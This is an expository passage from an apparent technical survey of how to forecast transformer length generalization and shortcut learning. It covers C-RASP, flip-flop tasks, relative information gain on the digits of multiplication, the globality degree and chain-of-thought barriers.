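In (ab+bbaa)*, the total is −1 both after b and after bba. A second total separates these states. It goes up by 1 when a b takes the first total to −2, and down by 1 when an a brings the first total back to 0. It is 0 after b and 1 after bba, so the language is in C-RASP.

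In (ab+aabb)*, the first total is 1 after both a and aab. To separate them, a second total would have to change over the middle two symbols of aabb and change back by the end of the block. The final b of aabb must have the same weight as the b of ab, because both take the first total from 1 to 0. In ab, that weight only cancels the weight of the a before it, so it can't also cancel a change in the middle of aabb. The procedure therefore can't find a second total that works, and the language is outside C-RASP.

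Yang, Veseli and colleagues proved that the regular languages in C-RASP are those that a cascade of bracket-matchers, each with a fixed maximum depth, can recognize. The bracket-matchers replace the flip-flops and simple groups of Krohn–Rhodes theory, which C-RASP can't express.

The language (ab+bba)* passes the quick test but is outside C-RASP. The letter weights in each block, ab and bba, must add up to zero, which is only possible if a and b both have weight zero.

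| Language | Aperiodic | At most one idempotent per R-class | In C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | No | Yes | No |
| Flip-flop | Yes | No | No |
| (ab)* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (ab+bbaa)* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (ab+aabb)* | Yes | No | No |
| (ab+bba)* | Yes | Yes | No |

The procedure takes polynomial time in the size of the syntactic monoid, and the automaton version takes polynomial time in the number of states.

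### The experiment on 125 languages

To test the forecasts, Yang, Veseli and colleagues assembled 125 regular languages, some from earlier papers and most from a random generator of regular expressions. For each language, they trained small GPT-2 models to output the automaton's state after every symbol, using a sample of 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. They then tested the models on strings of up to 500 symbols.

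The networks had no positional encoding, to match the version of C-RASP in the theorem. The experimenters also inserted a separator after each symbol and had the networks output the state at each separator. Without separators, a network can solve some tasks by reading the answer directly from its current input. One such task is tracking whether the latest symbol is a b, which has the same monoid as the flip-flop. With separators, the network has to retrieve even the latest symbol through attention.

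The results matched the forecasts closely. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but fell sharply on the others, usually soon after strings passed 50 symbols. About half of the 125 languages are in C-RASP, so always predicting failure would have been right only about half the time. The pattern held when the 100 generated languages were given ten times as much data, and it also held on 50 additional, more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

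These results show best-case performance because of how the experimenters selected networks. For each language, they tried at least 54 combinations of size and learning rate. Among the combinations that reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on the longest test strings. They then trained networks with that combination from new random starting weights until five runs reached 100% at the training lengths, and plotted the best run.

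Selecting networks by their accuracy on long strings makes the negative forecasts more convincing, because networks trained on languages outside C-RASP failed even with this advantage. It makes the positive forecasts less convincing, because the results show that some network generalizes, but an engineer who has only short strings can't find it this way. The averages over the five runs show the same split between languages, so the choice of run matters little, but the choice of size and learning rate still relied on the long strings.

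The experiment also gives little evidence that the full procedure forecasts better than the quick test, because very few of the languages pass the quick test but fall outside C-RASP. Researchers knew of the failures on parity and the flip-flop before C-RASP existed, so these are not new forecasts. The randomly generated languages are a fairer trial, because an algorithm determined which of them were in C-RASP.

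Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell had been more pessimistic in 2025, arguing that transformers length-generalize only if every R-class has a single element, which would exclude even (ab)*. Yang, Veseli and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Li and Cotterell tested only three languages in C-RASP but outside their own smaller class, and they trained networks to classify whole strings instead of predicting states or next symbols. If the second reason is right, the forecast depends on the form of the training labels as well as on the language.

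The point where the procedure gets stuck suggests a rule that a failing network may have learned, but none of this confirms it. For example, a network that tracks only the first total in (ab+aabb)* would accept aababb, which is not in the language, because the total stays between 0 and 2 and ends at 0. The accuracy curves do not show whether the networks make this mistake.

### One bit of memory

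Parity, the flip-flop and (ab)* all have automata with only two or three states, but transformers generalize only on (ab)*. Memory demand, measured by the number of states, therefore predicts generalization poorly. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on the flip-flop, which needs only one bit of memory.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained networks on sequences of "write", "read" and "ignore" instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the bit must match the one that followed the latest "write". The training sequences had 512 symbols, and 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The researchers then tested the networks on sequences that differed only in their mix of instructions. Sparse sequences had 98% "ignore" instructions, with about one "write" per hundred instructions, and dense sequences had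 10% "ignore" instructions.

The transformers could appear perfect on new sequences of the same kind as the training data, but they made occasional errors on sparse and dense sequences. The error rates varied widely between random seeds and even within one training run. The experiments covered 10,625 transformers with different sizes and settings. Some changes reduced the error rate by orders of magnitude, but none reliably removed the errors on both sparse and dense sequences. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

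Liu and colleagues suggest that the errors have several causes. Attention may spread too thinly over a long sequence, or it may concentrate on the wrong write. In one network they examined, it fixed on an early write instead of the latest one. A simple proxy that uses only the most recent symbols would miss older writes, which could explain the errors on sparse sequences. But it would not explain the errors on dense sequences, where the latest write is usually close. It would also predict near-chance accuracy on sparse sequences, and the transformers got most of those right.

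The best remedy was to include the rare cases in training. With a mixture of sparse, dense and intermediate sequences, errors became far less common, and 6 of 25 runs had none that the tests could detect. The algebra of the task was the same, so a forecast of failure also depends on how training and test conditions differ. C-RASP membership concerns generalization to longer strings and doesn't give an error rate at lengths covered in training.

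A flip-flop becomes much easier if every write changes the stored value. The writes must then alternate, as the symbols do in (ab)*, and a program can find the current value by counting. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to a more practical task, checking whether a list of actions is legal and reaches a goal. In one example, the actions add balls of a given colour to a bag or remove them. If an action is legal only when it changes the contents, the number of additions minus the number of removals shows whether the colour is in the bag. If redundant actions are legal, the checker has to find the last action that involved that colour, and the task contains a flip-flop.

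Sarrof and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of objects, plan checking is always in the extended C-RASP when every listed effect must change something or when actions can only make facts true. Some planning problems with redundant effects fall outside it, as do some in which an action's effect depends on the current state. One of the latter, based on the puzzle Lights Out, contains parity. Their experiments on several planning problems agreed with the forecasts.

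### How much training a positive forecast needs

A forecast of success would be more useful if it included how long the training strings need to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP in general, even if the maximum program size is known and the learner sees every string up to that length. This is already true for programs that nest one count inside another, as the program for (ab)* does.

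The proof uses equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts only strings whose symbol counts solve it. To check that x · y = z, for example, the program can require a block of x's followed by y further blocks, each with as many z's as there were x's. If the equation has no solution, the program accepts nothing. A learner can't distinguish this case from one where the smallest solution is enormous until the training strings are long enough to include that solution. A formula for a sufficient training length would let us decide whether any such equation has a solution, by checking all strings up to that length. Yuri Matiyasevich settled Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide this for every equation, so no such formula exists.

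The situation is better if programs can count only up to fixed thresholds. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that this restricted version, C-RASP₊, matches transformers with a fixed number of bits of precision, even inside attention. In the worst case, the training length it needs is exponential in the size of the program. For example, the rule "at least 2²⁰ a's" takes only a few symbols to write, but every string that satisfies it has more than a million.

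Bounded versions of parity show that a task can be in C-RASP and still be too hard for transformers to learn in practice. A string belongs to such a language if it has an even number of 1s and at most 2k of them. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4, ..., 2k). This is essentially the lookup table that served as a shortcut for parity, except that here it is correct on strings of every length. The forecast is therefore that transformers will generalize.

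In September 2026, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues found in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that transformers fail once k is moderately large. For comparison, the researchers trained the same four-layer transformer to decide whether a string has more than k 1s, with k from 2 to 64 and test strings up to three times as long as the training strings. On this simpler task, accuracy in the longest range of test lengths was at least 93.8% for every k.

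They explain this by the length of the program. The rule "more than k 1s" takes one number of about log k digits to write down, while the bounded parity rule needs a list that grows in proportion to k. Zetzsche and colleagues proved that, for both kinds of task, a number of training strings exponential in the program's size is enough. That number is polynomial in k for the simple threshold but exponential in k for bounded parity. The result is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity needs that many examples, though the failures are consistent with that. A forecaster should therefore ask how long the shortest program is, as well as whether one exists.

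### Why counting examples can mislead

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) showed that training networks on many datasets and comparing their accuracy with the number of relevant examples can give the wrong answer about how much data a task needs. One example is an automaton that generates both strings of only a's, which transformers learn easily, and strings from a version of parity. A single probability determines how often each kind appears, and lowering the share of parity strings also changes the typical length of the strings in the dataset. If the network then does badly on parity, the cause could be the small number of examples, the change in length or the difficulty of parity itself.

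The usual method generates datasets from many automata and groups them by how often the chosen feature occurs. But automata that produce the feature often are overrepresented among the datasets with high counts, and they may differ in other ways that matter. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead developed a sampling method that makes the feature occur an exact number of times, whichever automaton generates the data. They then compared each network's predicted probabilities with the true ones, state by state.

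The two methods gave different learning curves even for the simple automaton with two branches. Across many random automata with dozens of states, the trend from the usual method was the opposite of the causal one. The controlled method still showed the known gap between architectures on parity. As parity examples became more common, the transformer's error in the "odd" state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of it.

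This matters most for forecasts at level 2, which use the frequencies in the training distribution. But languages inside and outside C-RASP may also differ in other ways, such as the typical length of their strings or the number of states. Comparing (ab+bbaa)* with (ab+aabb)* helps address this, because both languages use one block of two symbols and one of four, with equal numbers of a's and b's in each block. Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on both with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, and only those trained on (ab+bbaa)* generalized.

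## Experiments on compositional tasks: predicting which partial answers are learned

C-RASP helps predict whether a transformer will fail on longer strings, but not what the network will do instead. The network's behavior is easier to predict when the answer has several parts, such as the digits of a product. Some parts depend on only a small piece of the input. Before training, a forecaster can work out which parts these are and which input features a network is likely to use as proxies.

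### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes such tasks with *computation graphs*. A computation graph has a node for every value an algorithm computes, and arrows run to each value from the values that produced it. The graph starts at the inputs and ends at the answer.

Long multiplication of 37 × 48 starts with the digits 3, 7, 4 and 8 as inputs. Multiplying 7 by 8 gives 56, so the algorithm writes 6 and carries 5. Multiplying 3 by 8 and adding the carry gives 29, which completes the first row, 296. The same steps with the 4 give 148, or 1,480 after the shift, and the two rows add up to 1,776.

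The *depth* of the graph is the number of steps on the longest path from an input to the answer. Here that path has six steps: multiply 7 by 8, take the carry, add it to 24, split 29 into digits, join the digits into 296, and add the rows. The *width* roughly measures how many intermediate values the algorithm must hold at once. Dziri and colleagues calculated it from the most common distance between a node and the nearest input. They also divided the number of nodes by the depth and found that accuracy fell as this ratio rose. Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and its accuracy approached zero on larger ones.

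However, a graph describes only one algorithm, and a task can have several. A different method of multiplication would have a graph with a different depth and width, so these measures depend on the algorithm as well as the task specification.

### Relative information gain

To predict which parts of an answer a model could get right without working through the graph, Dziri and colleagues used *relative information gain*. This is the share of the uncertainty about an output Y that disappears when one learns some of the inputs, X:

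RelativeIG(Y; X) = I(X; Y) / H(Y) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output Y, or its uncertainty in bits. H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. The mutual information I(X; Y) is H(Y) minus H(Y | X). Dividing it by H(Y) gives a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means that X gives no information about Y and 1 means that X determines Y.

The last digit of 37 × 48 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so it is 6 whatever the other digits are. The last digits of the two factors therefore have a relative information gain of 1 for the last digit of the product. Just one of them still gives some information. Over all pairs of digits, the last digit of the product has an entropy of about 3.03 bits. If the known factor ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, all ten digits remain equally likely, which leaves 3.32 bits. If it ends in 2, 4, 6 or 8, five even digits remain equally likely,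 which leaves 2.32 bits. An ending of 5 leaves one bit, and an ending of 0 leaves none. The average is 2.36 bits, so the relative information gain from one factor's last digit is (3.03 − 2.36) / 3.03, or about 0.22.

The first digit of 37 × 48 is also fairly easy. Leading digits of 3 and 4 put the product between 30 × 40 = 1,200 and 39 × 49 = 1,911, so it must start with 1. The leading digits don't always settle the first digit, though. If both are 3, the product lies between 900 and 1,521, so the first of its four digits may be 0 or 1. The tens digit is harder because it depends on all four input digits. It is the last digit of 7 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 5 = 57, where the 5 is carried from 7 × 8 = 56.

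| Digit of the product | Known inputs | Two-digit factors | Five-digit factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Last digit of both factors | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Last | Last digit of one factor | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| First | First digit of both factors | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Second | First digit of both factors | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Second to last | Last digit of both factors | 0.110 | 0.101 |

This is a level 2 forecast. The calculation uses the frequencies of the inputs, and its only assumption about the network is that it learns rules with few inputs first. The rule for the last digit is exact, so it isn't a shortcut. The rule for the first digit is a shortcut, and its proxy is the pair of leading digits.

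### How well the predictions matched

GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often got the first and last digits of a product right even when the whole answer was wrong. They also learned patterns such as the number of trailing zeros. These results matched the predictions from relative information gain only qualitatively, because the measure ranks the digits but doesn't give an accuracy for each.

Dziri and colleagues found similar agreement on a second task, choosing numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours. For a list of ten, the first number alone has a relative information gain of 0.69 about whether to choose it. The gain is 0.61 for the last number and between 0.44 and 0.52 for the rest. The models were most accurate on the first choice, and GPT-4's accuracy on the last choice was also among its highest. GPT-3 often wrote too short a list for the researchers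 to check its accuracy on the last choice.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT had finished training before anyone did these calculations. Later researchers trained their own models, which is a fairer test. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) describes two language models fine-tuned on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% for digits at both ends of the answer but about 10% for those in the middle, no better than guessing.

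Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, with the last digit of the product written first. The network learned the last two digits and the first digit almost immediately. It learned the third from last later and never learned the other four. It got about 81% of digits right, but only about 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer network did no better.

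Counting every input digit that an output digit depends on is a better predictor than the pairs in the table, which would not have predicted success on the second-to-last digit. The last digit of the product depends on two input digits, the second-to-last on four, and the third-to-last on six. The others depend on all eight, and of these the network learned only the first, which is nearly determined by the leading digits of the two factors.

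Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that language models were often right about the first digit of a product but often wrong about the last, contrary to the forecast that the last digit should be easiest. When the researchers supplied the correct higher digits of five-digit by five-digit products, the average probability that Llama 2-13B gave to the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Relative information gain doesn't account for the digits the model has already written, which usually include mistakes by the time it reaches the last one.

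Mutual information can also help explain the order of learning. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last, the reverse of the usual method, even when they had to write the units first. The researchers proved that a single input digit is informative about the top digit of the sum but not about any lower digit, unless it is combined with the carry from that lower digit's place to the next. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random number from 0 to 3, the networks failed to learn the lower digits too.

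By contrast, the networks learned the units digit early when multiplying a long number by a single digit. This difference is consistent with relative information gain, because the last digit of one factor gives some information about the last digit of the product, while three of the four units digits in a sum give none about the sum's last digit.

These forecasts apply to ordinary training and don't show what the architecture can do. Bai and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on four-digit multiplication with the same two-layer transformer by training it on written steps and gradually removing them. They also reached 99% without written steps by training the network to predict a running total for each digit. For 37 × 48, these totals are 56, 57, 17 and 1, and their last digits are the digits of the answer from right to left.

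Bai and colleagues attribute the original failure to the difficulty of learning long-range dependencies. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) argues that these dependencies come from how the computation is laid out, not from multiplication itself. With a suitable layout, 321 parameters are enough to multiply numbers of any length. A forecaster therefore needs to know the format of the inputs and outputs as well as the function that connects them.

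### Familiar fragments or accumulated errors

Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out its calculations didn't fix this, and neither did continuing for 420,000 training steps at a cost of $50,000.

Their explanation was that the model matched fragments of the computation graph it had seen before. For each value in the model's written working, they counted how often the part of the graph leading to it occurred in the training data. The counts were much higher for test problems the model got right. This is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier.

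Dziri and colleagues also offered another reason for failure on large problems. If each step has an independent probability ε of being wrong, all n steps are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-step calculation is correct only 37% of the time. A model that had learned the correct algorithm but made occasional errors would therefore also get worse as problems grew, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show that a model learned a shortcut.

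Several findings are hard to explain by slips alone:

- In long multiplication, the first digit of the answer depends on all the carries, so accumulated errors should affect it most. It is usually among the easiest.
- On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the model's correct answers followed working with at least one error. The answers seem not to have come from the working.
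- *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) reports that a LLaMA model learned the component operations perfectly but needed far more data to learn to combine them.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) gives a testable definition of pattern matching. Two fragments of input count as equivalent if swapping them leaves the output unchanged in enough of the training examples. A pattern matcher can answer a new input only if a series of such swaps turns it into an input from training. The inputs that can be converted this way form the *coverage* of the training set, which a forecaster can work out without a model. A network that reliably gives correct answers outside the coverage must be doing something other than pattern matching.

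### The globality degree

Relative information gain measures how much a chosen set of inputs reveals. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, asked how large the set must be before it reveals anything useful. The *globality degree* of a task is the smallest k for which some set S of k input tokens satisfies

I(X[S], P̂_X; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ

for some constant c, where n is the length of the input. X[S] are the tokens in the set, Y is the answer, and P̂_X is the histogram of the input, which records how often each token occurs. The histogram comes free because a transformer can easily average over all positions.

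Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if its globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer. "Efficiently" means that the network size and the amount of training grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

Abbe and colleagues' main example is the *cycle task*. The input lists the edges of a graph that is either one ring of 2n vertices or two rings of n, and the question is whether two given vertices are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. The amount of training needed rose roughly exponentially with n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task when n was 7 or more, even after 100,000 steps and about 51 million examples. They also proved that learning fails on a variant with one ring or three, under assumptions that include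 attention in both directions and random initial weights.

A task can have a low globality degree and still be hard for transformers to learn. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives the example of parity, whose degree is low because the histogram already contains the number of 1s. The degree also depends on the training distribution. When Abbe and colleagues mixed smaller rings into the training data, the network began to beat chance on n = 7 within 30,000 steps.

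### From a low degree to a named proxy

If the globality degree is low, some small set of inputs is informative, and that set may contain a proxy. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to determine whether a path led from one vertex to another in random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 one-way edges. Vertices with more edges are more likely to be connected, so the two vertices in the question and the histogram provide some information about the answer. The transformer's accuracy of about 80% therefore doesn't establish that it followed paths.

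The network used the number of edges at the start and destination vertices as a proxy for whether a path connected them. A rule that answers "no" if no edge leaves the start or none enters the destination, and "yes" otherwise, is right about 82% of the time. It also agreed with almost every "no" the network gave. On graphs made only of rings, where every vertex has one edge in and one edge out, the network always answered "yes", and its accuracy fell to 50%, even for paths of two steps.

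Abbe and colleagues identified this rule after training. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a network will learn such a rule. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine connectivity in graphs whose diameter, the greatest distance between two connected vertices, is at most 3ᴸ. This limit is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. Training on graphs within the limit moves the network towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs with larger diameters moves it towards a rule based on the number of edges at each vertex. The outcome depends on whether most of the training graphs are within the limit. When the researchers removed the graphs that exceeded it, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

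This level 3 forecast is more useful than a prediction of failure alone because it identifies the proxy, the conditions under which the network will adopt it, and a possible way to change the training data to prevent this.

### What a scratchpad changes

A scratchpad can replace one high-globality task with many low-globality ones. In the cycle task, the model can write down the path from the first vertex, one vertex at a time, until it reaches the second vertex or returns to the start. Each step requires finding only one edge, and the globality degree falls to 3 for graphs of any size. Transformers trained on such paths learned the task easily. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) describes how written steps similarly reduce the memory needed for multiplication, from an amount that grows with the square of the number of digits to one that stays roughly constant.

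A scratchpad can introduce its own shortcut. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on graphs of 24 vertices where the path always took 6 steps, then tested it on graphs of the same size with 12-step paths. The model was perfect on 6-step paths but failed on 12-step paths because it had fitted the length of the scratchpads in training. They fixed this with an *inductive scratchpad*, in which the model sees only the question and its latest step. The same method extended addition from 10 digits in training to 18 in testing.

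These models learned from correct worked steps. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a scratchpad does not lower the barrier if training checks only the final answer and the model has to discover useful steps itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning on final answers can teach step-by-step reasoning on a related task, finding the end of a chain of edges, but only with the right training data. The conjecture and the proof need not conflict, because a training set that includes easy cases can have a lower globality degree.

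### The same barrier in images

*Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) extended the globality degree to images by counting patches instead of tokens. A patch with whiskers suggests that a photograph shows a cat, but a few patches of a maze reveal almost nothing about whether two points are connected.

To check this, they hid random patches during training and testing. A pretrained vision model still did well on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with 90% of each image hidden. On drawings of the cycle task with 12 vertices, it couldn't learn once 30% was hidden. Without intermediate steps, vision models with 22 to 632 million parameters did no better than chance on the harder versions of the tasks.

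The visual equivalent of a scratchpad is a sketch that colours in everything reachable from a starting point. Models that drew the whole sketch at once could learn several of the tasks if they were large enough, but on mazes with longer paths than those in training, their accuracy was 54.4%. Models that drew the sketch in stages, drawing each stage from only the previous one, reached 99.8%.

### Newer models

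Models now fail at larger problem sizes than they did in 2023. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 4.5, reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning. The frontier models it covers still could not solve five-digit multiplications unless they could write out their reasoning. The forecast of difficulty therefore still holds in part for answers given without written reasoning, but the size at which models fail is not a fixed property of the task.

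Logic puzzles show a similar shift. Dziri and colleagues tested models on Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and with what pet. Accuracy fell to near zero as the puzzles grew. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o3-mini solved 88% of large puzzles in one benchmark. Adding five irrelevant clues lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on puzzles of one size.

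Some trained models still make more errors on larger puzzles. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports an error rate of 22% on large puzzles and 80% on extra-large ones for a model trained with feedback from a logic solver. Many wrong solutions were plausible cell by cell but used the same value twice, which the rules forbid. This is the kind of mistake to expect from a model that gets local parts right without combining them, although this model's working may also have contained slips.

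More written reasoning does not always help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), all three models tested on such puzzles became less accurate as their reasoning got longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models of the time failed completely on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with eight or more disks. Eight disks take at least 255 moves, so even a small chance of error on each move could explain much of this failure.

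Zhao and colleagues tested ten open language models on word problems that required adding several numbers. Accuracy fell for all ten as the researchers included up to six more numbers of the same kind. The models often left out a number or counted one twice. Relative information gain would not have predicted these errors, because it concerns the digits of the answer.

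## The same task given to different learners

Relative information gain relies on the assumption that the learner picks up rules with few inputs before rules with many, which nothing in the task specification supports.

### Many rules fit the same examples

A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. Most people would continue it with 10, using the rule 2n. But the rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives the same first four numbers, because the product is zero for each of them, and then gives 34. If the fifth number were known to be 10, that would rule out this formula, but multiplying the product by (n − 5) would make a new one that fits all five.

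*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) makes the same point with an invented word. Two learners see a blue triangle and hear it called a "blick". The one that generalizes by shape will apply the word to a red triangle, and the one that generalizes by colour will apply it to a blue square.

Two learners given the same task may learn different rules, which is a serious objection to forecasting shortcuts from the task. The specification fixes the correct rule, but training supplies only some of the inputs, and many rules fit those. The learner's *inductive bias* determines which of these rules it settles on. If two learners settle on different rules from the same data, a forecast that uses only the specification and the data will be wrong about at least one learner.

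The objection succeeds against any forecast at levels 1 and 2 that names a single rule for all learners, but not against level 3, because engineers choose the architecture and training method before the run and a forecaster can take both into account. Experiments would have to show how far these choices determine the outcome. They usually won't determine it completely, because the initial weights and the order of the training examples depend on random numbers. A forecaster could look up those numbers in advance, but nobody knows how to work out their effect without running the training.

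### Networks with a stack or a tape

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks to compare architectures. They ranked the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies formal languages by the memory an automaton needs to process them. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of states. Tasks at the next level need a stack, a pile of stored symbols from which the automaton can read only the top one. Tasks at the highest level tested need a tape, on which the automaton can reach every stored symbol.

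The networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of output symbols they got right on four of the tasks. Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the others.

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fixed states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
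| Reverse a string | Stack | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Write a string twice | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Sort symbols | Tape | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

Suppose a forecaster had predicted that each network would score at least 90% on exactly the tasks its kind of memory allows. The prediction would have been right on all 15 tasks for the plain recurrent network, 14 for the network with a stack and 11 for the one with a tape. The network with a tape failed on binary multiplication, for example, which takes more steps than it had available. However, Delétang and colleagues used these same results to place the architectures on the Chomsky hierarchy, so the agreement is not strictly a forecast.

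The hierarchy predicted transformers' performance poorly. Transformers succeeded on only two tasks, one from the bottom level and one from the top. The bottom-level task requires only comparing the first and last symbols, and the top-level task is sorting, which a network can do by counting. C-RASP, which came two years later, predicts transformers' performance better because it is based on counting.

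### Limits that survive pretraining

All these networks started from random weights. A pretrained language model is a different learner, even with the same architecture, because its weights already reflect a large amount of text. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the predictions from C-RASP still hold for pretrained models.

Their first kind of task was retrieval. In the string k7b7m, for instance, the symbol to the right of the first 7 is b, and the symbol to the right of the last 7 is m. The extended C-RASP can express retrieval when the queried symbol occurs once, or when the task asks about its first occurrence. It can't express retrieval from the last occurrence, which amounts to a flip-flop. The second kind of task was copying, which C-RASP can express only if no symbol repeats. In theory, retrieving the symbol to the left should be as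 easy as retrieving the one to the right, and copying backwards should be as easy as copying forwards.

Prompted without further training, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did not fit this pattern. They were consistently better at looking right and copying forwards. They did badly at retrieving from the first occurrence, which should be easy, but copied strings of up to 50 repeating symbols almost perfectly, even though this should be hard.

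The predicted difficulty with copying did appear in longer texts. When the models copied nonsense paragraphs of about 500 tokens, their errors began almost exclusively at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph, so the current token alone didn't determine the next one.

Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Accuracy stayed perfect on every task in C-RASP and fell on all the others.

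They traced the difference between forward and backward copying to particular attention heads. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Pretraining had made these stronger than the mirror-image heads, which copy the token that preceded it. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and disabling the mirror-image heads did the reverse.

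A level 3 forecast was therefore right about the fine-tuned model, though the researchers fine-tuned only one model and counted only runs whose training loss reached zero. Predicting the prompted models' behavior would have required level 4 measurements of what pretraining had strengthened.

Initial weights can also change what a model learns from new data. Hu, Petty and colleagues, in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, briefly trained transformers on strings of matching brackets before training them on English. These models became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones than models trained on English alone.

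### Written steps on longer problems

Looking up a last occurrence and copying repeated symbols are also common operations in a chain of thought. For example, a model that has written several values for a variable must find the latest one. In April 2026, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this limits what a chain of thought can achieve on problems longer than those in training.

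The theorem covers models with a fixed set of symbols and standard positional encodings. If the extended C-RASP can generate the written steps for a yes-or-no task, the task is in TC⁰. Tracking permutations in S5 is probably outside TC⁰. If so, the C-RASP guarantee can't cover longer sequences of permutations, whatever steps the model writes.

For tasks inside TC⁰, the format of the chain-of-thought steps matters. C-RASP can't express parity directly, but a C-RASP program can compute it with a chain of thought. The program alternates between writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written more words than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", so the answer is "odd". The program only has to compare two counts and check the previous word. Transformers trained on such steps with inputs of up to 30 symbols remained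 accurate on inputs of up to 60, while those trained with a standard scratchpad failed.

Kraus and colleagues also found a way around the limit for harder tasks. They gave each position its own label, or *signpost*, and recorded both the old and new values at every change. The current value can then be found by counting the changes. If a cell starts at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell now holds 1. With an unlimited supply of signposts, a chain of thought in this format can simulate any Turing machine, and length generalization is still guaranteed.

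On S5, transformers with signposts generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. These results come from the three best runs, which the researchers chose partly for accuracy on longer inputs.

The algebra of the task can also determine how far a chain of thought generalizes. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves this for one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent. In some tasks, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with rotations of a dial. Attention then concentrates on the relevant step, and the model generalizes to much longer sequences. In other tasks, many actions connect the same two states. For example, if a ball is under one of five cups, 24 different shuffles move it from the first cup to the third. Attention then spreads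 to irrelevant steps, and the model generalizes only to a fixed multiple of the training length.

### Two rules for forming a question

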